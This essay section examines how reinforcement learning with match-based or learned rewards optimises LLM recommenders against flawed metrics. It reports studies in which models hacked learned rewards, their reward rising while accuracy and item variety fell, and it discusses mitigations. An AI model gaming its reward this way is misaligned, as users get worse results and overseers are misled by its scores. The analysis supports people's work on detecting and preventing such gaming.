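Choosing among 100 finished systems optimises only weakly against a metric. Training optimises much more strongly, because it adjusts hundreds of millions of numbers inside a model to raise the score. Since 2025, several teams have used reinforcement learning to train recommenders built on language models, with match-based scores or learned rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model produces recommendations, receives a score for each one (the reward), and learns to make high-scoring recommendations more often.

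A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model suggest several items for the same user and compares their rewards:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model suggests 16 products, and one matches the customer's next recorded purchase. The match gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so the average is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is 0.24. The match has an advantage of 3.9, and each of the others has −0.26. Training makes the match more likely and the other 15 less likely, including any the customer would have loved but never came across.

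Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation*, penalise wrong items more heavily the more confident the model was about them. This improves the offline scores, but if the model correctly ranks a good product first and the log doesn't contain it, that product gets the largest penalty.

The offline gains are substantial. Tan and colleagues report improvements of 27%, 12% and 9% over earlier recommenders on three datasets. In *Rec-R1*, Lin, Wang and Qian (2025) trained a language model to rewrite shoppers' search queries, with the search engine's nDCG@100 as the reward. For video games, nDCG@100 rose from 12.4 to 33.9 out of 100, compared with 26.1 when GPT-4o rewrote the queries. For predicting a customer's next beauty purchase, recall@10 rose from 1.3% to 3.5%, but the best specialised models reached 4.1%.

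*Rec-R1* calls the metric the "true recommendation objective". Lin and colleagues also argue that calculating the reward by a fixed rule, rather than with a learned model, helps prevent reward hacking, in which a system raises its reward without doing the task better. A fixed rule does remove one source of error, the learned model. But the click metric in the news feed example was also a fixed rule, and the optimiser exploited it even though clicks were counted correctly. Lin and colleagues suggest that a deployed system could take its correct answers from click logs, which would bring exposure bias into the reward.

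The way these papers choose a reward is also somewhat circular. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) compared four rewards, including exact matches and a mix of nDCG and recall, and found that nDCG alone gave the best results on every evaluation metric. *Reasoning to Rank* (2026) also trains on nDCG. Doing well on held-out records shows that a model generalises beyond its training examples, but the reward and the test both rely on the log, so they have the same gaps.

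### Documented exploitation of a reward

The clearest cases of exploitation involve learned rewards. Tan and colleagues tried two alternatives to exact matching. One rewarded products whose text resembled that of the correct product, and the other scored each suggestion with an existing recommender, SASRec. Both rewards kept rising during training while accuracy fell. On Amazon's industrial products, the final nDCG@10 was 0.039 with text similarity and 0.041 with SASRec's scores, compared with 0.122 for exact matching. The model trained on SASRec's scores was about half as accurate as SASRec itself, which reached 0.081.

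Kong, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniOneRec*, also found that accuracy fell when they used an existing recommender's scores as the reward, and they suspected reward hacking. The two papers share several authors and much of their method, so the second is not a fully independent confirmation. Both papers measure accuracy with a match-based score, so some of the products that matched badly may have been reasonable alternatives, though a fall of two-thirds is hard to explain that way.

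Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, found part of the cause. They split SASRec's score for user u and item i into two parts:

r(u, i) = m(i) + ε(u, i)

Here m(i) is the item's average score across many users, and ε(u, i) is this user's score minus that average. Suppose a best-selling shampoo averages 8 and scores 8.5 for a particular customer, while a less popular one averages 4 and scores 6 for her. The best-seller has the higher raw score, but the less popular shampoo has the higher ε, 2 compared with 0.5, because it suits her unusually well.

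Li and colleagues trained the same model with different rewards and counted how many products each version ranked first for at least one of 15,750 customers. The table gives results for beauty products from one of their four set-ups.

| Reward | Different products ranked first | Hit rate@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 1,317 | 0.085 |
| Exact match and rank | 1,659 | 0.088 |
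| SASRec's score | 837 | 0.084 |
| Product's average score only | 32 | 0.032 |
| SASRec's score minus the average | 1,830 | 0.081 |

Training on SASRec's score cut the variety of products ranked first by 36%, but the hit rate hardly changed, so a researcher who looked only at the hit rate would have missed the drop in variety. Across the four set-ups, variety fell by 36% to 80%. SASRec itself ranked 3,407 different products first, so a model that makes varied recommendations can still be a bad source of rewards.

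The narrowing also reduced the hit rate for customers whose held-out product was moderately popular, by between 9% and 56% depending on the set-up. Exact matching did not cause a similar collapse in these tests. All of this evidence is offline, though, and more variety is not necessarily better for customers.

### Did live users confirm the gains?

The live results are mixed. JD, a Chinese online shop, tested two versions of a recommender on its home page for a month. According to *GenRec* (2026), the version without reinforcement learning increased clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3% over the existing system. With reinforcement learning, the increases were 9.5% and 8.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the new recommender rather than from reinforcement learning. Each version was significantly better than the existing system, but the difference between the two could still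 be noise.

*Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) used predicted clicks to steer a model as it made recommendations, without retraining it. In a two-week test on Kuaishou's live streams, the click rate rose by 0.39% and watch time by 0.69%. The rise in watch time is some evidence that the system was not just collecting accidental clicks.

In *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026), reinforcement learning at a third company improved some offline rewards, but the changes in live engagement over two weeks were small and not statistically significant.

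These experiments measured what people clicked, watched and bought. People can click, watch and buy more without being better off, as the evidence on engagement targets showed, so an increase in clicks in a live experiment does not rule out the problem in the news feed example.

### A parallel from explanations

Research on automatic explanations has a similar problem. Researchers often score a computer's explanation by its overlap with one that a person wrote. *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations* (Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie, 2021) compared automatic scores with people's ratings of explanations of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how probabilities depend on each other. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best of the 11 scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with the ratings.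 The human ratings for clarity and informativeness had a correlation of 0.82 with each other.

The 0.82 compares two qualities, not two raters, so it isn't an upper limit on how well an automatic score could do. Part of it may come from a halo effect. The 0.39 is the stronger evidence, and *e-ViL* (2021) found a lower figure, 0.29, for the best automatic score on 3,566 explanations of answers about images.

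Schuff and colleagues also looked for Goodhart's law on a public leaderboard for systems that answer questions and point to the supporting facts. They had 75 people rate the output of ten leaderboard systems and five artificial ones. When they compared systems submitted within the same 12 months, the correlation between leaderboard score and human ratings fell from moderately positive in earlier periods to around zero or below in later ones.

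Goodhart's law predicts this drop in correlation, but with only ten systems spread over several periods, each period has too few for a stable correlation. Later systems may also have been closer in quality, which would lower the correlation even if nobody had exploited the score.

Better proxies seem possible. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans* (2024), ChatGPT's ratings of informativeness and clarity correlated with people's at 0.64 to 0.89. For recommendations, Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, propose a score for explanations such as "because you watched these three films". They delete the three films from the person's history, retrain the recommender and see how close it comes to dropping the recommendation. In a study with 400 people, the score agreed with participants' judgements better than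 conventional scores did. Anyone who trains a system to maximise the score would still need to check it again, against people's judgements of the new system's explanations.

### What could prevent this?

One safeguard is to limit how far training can push a metric. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, called a KL penalty, for moving away from the starting model, and it needs no new data. When Li and colleagues made this penalty ten times stronger, the number of different products ranked first rose only from 837 to 847. A much stronger penalty might have worked, but it would also have blocked useful changes.

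Gentler training reduced the damage. In another of Li and colleagues' set-ups, the starting model ranked 857 different products first. The learning rate sets the size of each change to the model, and the number of products fell to 776 after training with a low rate, 544 with a medium rate and 482 with a high rate. In the news feed example, capping b at 0.1 would have kept the value at 0.8 instead of −1, but readers would still have been better off with no optimisation.

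*Adaptive Loss Balancing* describes a more selective limit, which applies reinforcement learning only to examples where the reward seems reliable. In a week-long live test, users saw and clicked on more product categories. The earlier version without this limit ran in a different period, so the two results are hard to compare.

Correcting a known fault in the reward worked better than limiting the training. Subtracting each product's average score more than doubled the variety in the table. This takes little computation, but somebody has to find the fault first. It can also overcorrect, since some products have a high average because they are good. The hit rate on beauty products fell slightly, from 0.084 to 0.081.

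Re-validating the metric on the optimised system's own output is the most direct answer to extremal Goodhart, but it requires surveying many people. If 70% of members are satisfied with the current recommender, a service needs about 3,750 survey answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 67%. At a 3% response rate, that means asking 125,000 people per version, which is feasible for a large platform but not for a small shop. Live tests can serve the same purpose when behaviour is a good enough outcome. One such test showed that the higher rewards in *Adaptive Loss Balancing* had not clearly changed engagement. Testing versions from several stages of training would also show roughly where further optimisation stops helping.

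A company can also keep one measure that it never optimises. Li and colleagues' count of different products was such a measure. It was not part of the original reward, and it showed a change that the hit rate did not show. Keeping the measure separate is difficult. If managers reject every version that does badly on it, they are selecting on it, and its noise and omissions also affect which versions they keep. The measure must also be able to detect the relevant harm. Minutes watched would be a poor check on a system trained to get clicks if sensational videos increase both.

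Random exposure helps with feedback loops. In the example with comedies and thrillers, suppose the service shows a randomly chosen kind of film on 1% of visits. On these visits, people play their preferred kind 80% of the time and the other kind 40%, so the engineers can see that personalisation would work. After they switch to the personalised system, each random visit has a 60% chance of a play instead of 80%, which lowers the overall rate by only 0.2 percentage points. The drop per random visit is bigger with a large catalogue, where most films suit hardly anyone, but a service can choose at random from a shortlist of plausible films instead.

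The best support for collecting random data is Schnabel and colleagues' test on the Yahoo music ratings, but it measured prediction accuracy, not whether random exposure protects a live service over time. Random exposure also wouldn't have solved the problem in the news feed, because people click on sensational articles even when the service picks them at random.

Regular satisfaction surveys could reveal that problem if they ask whether the articles were worth reading. They need the same large number of answers as re-validation, and the members who respond may not be typical. People can also be wrong about what helps them. Schuff and colleagues describe an experiment with two decision-support systems in which participants rated one as more helpful and trustworthy but performed significantly better with the other.
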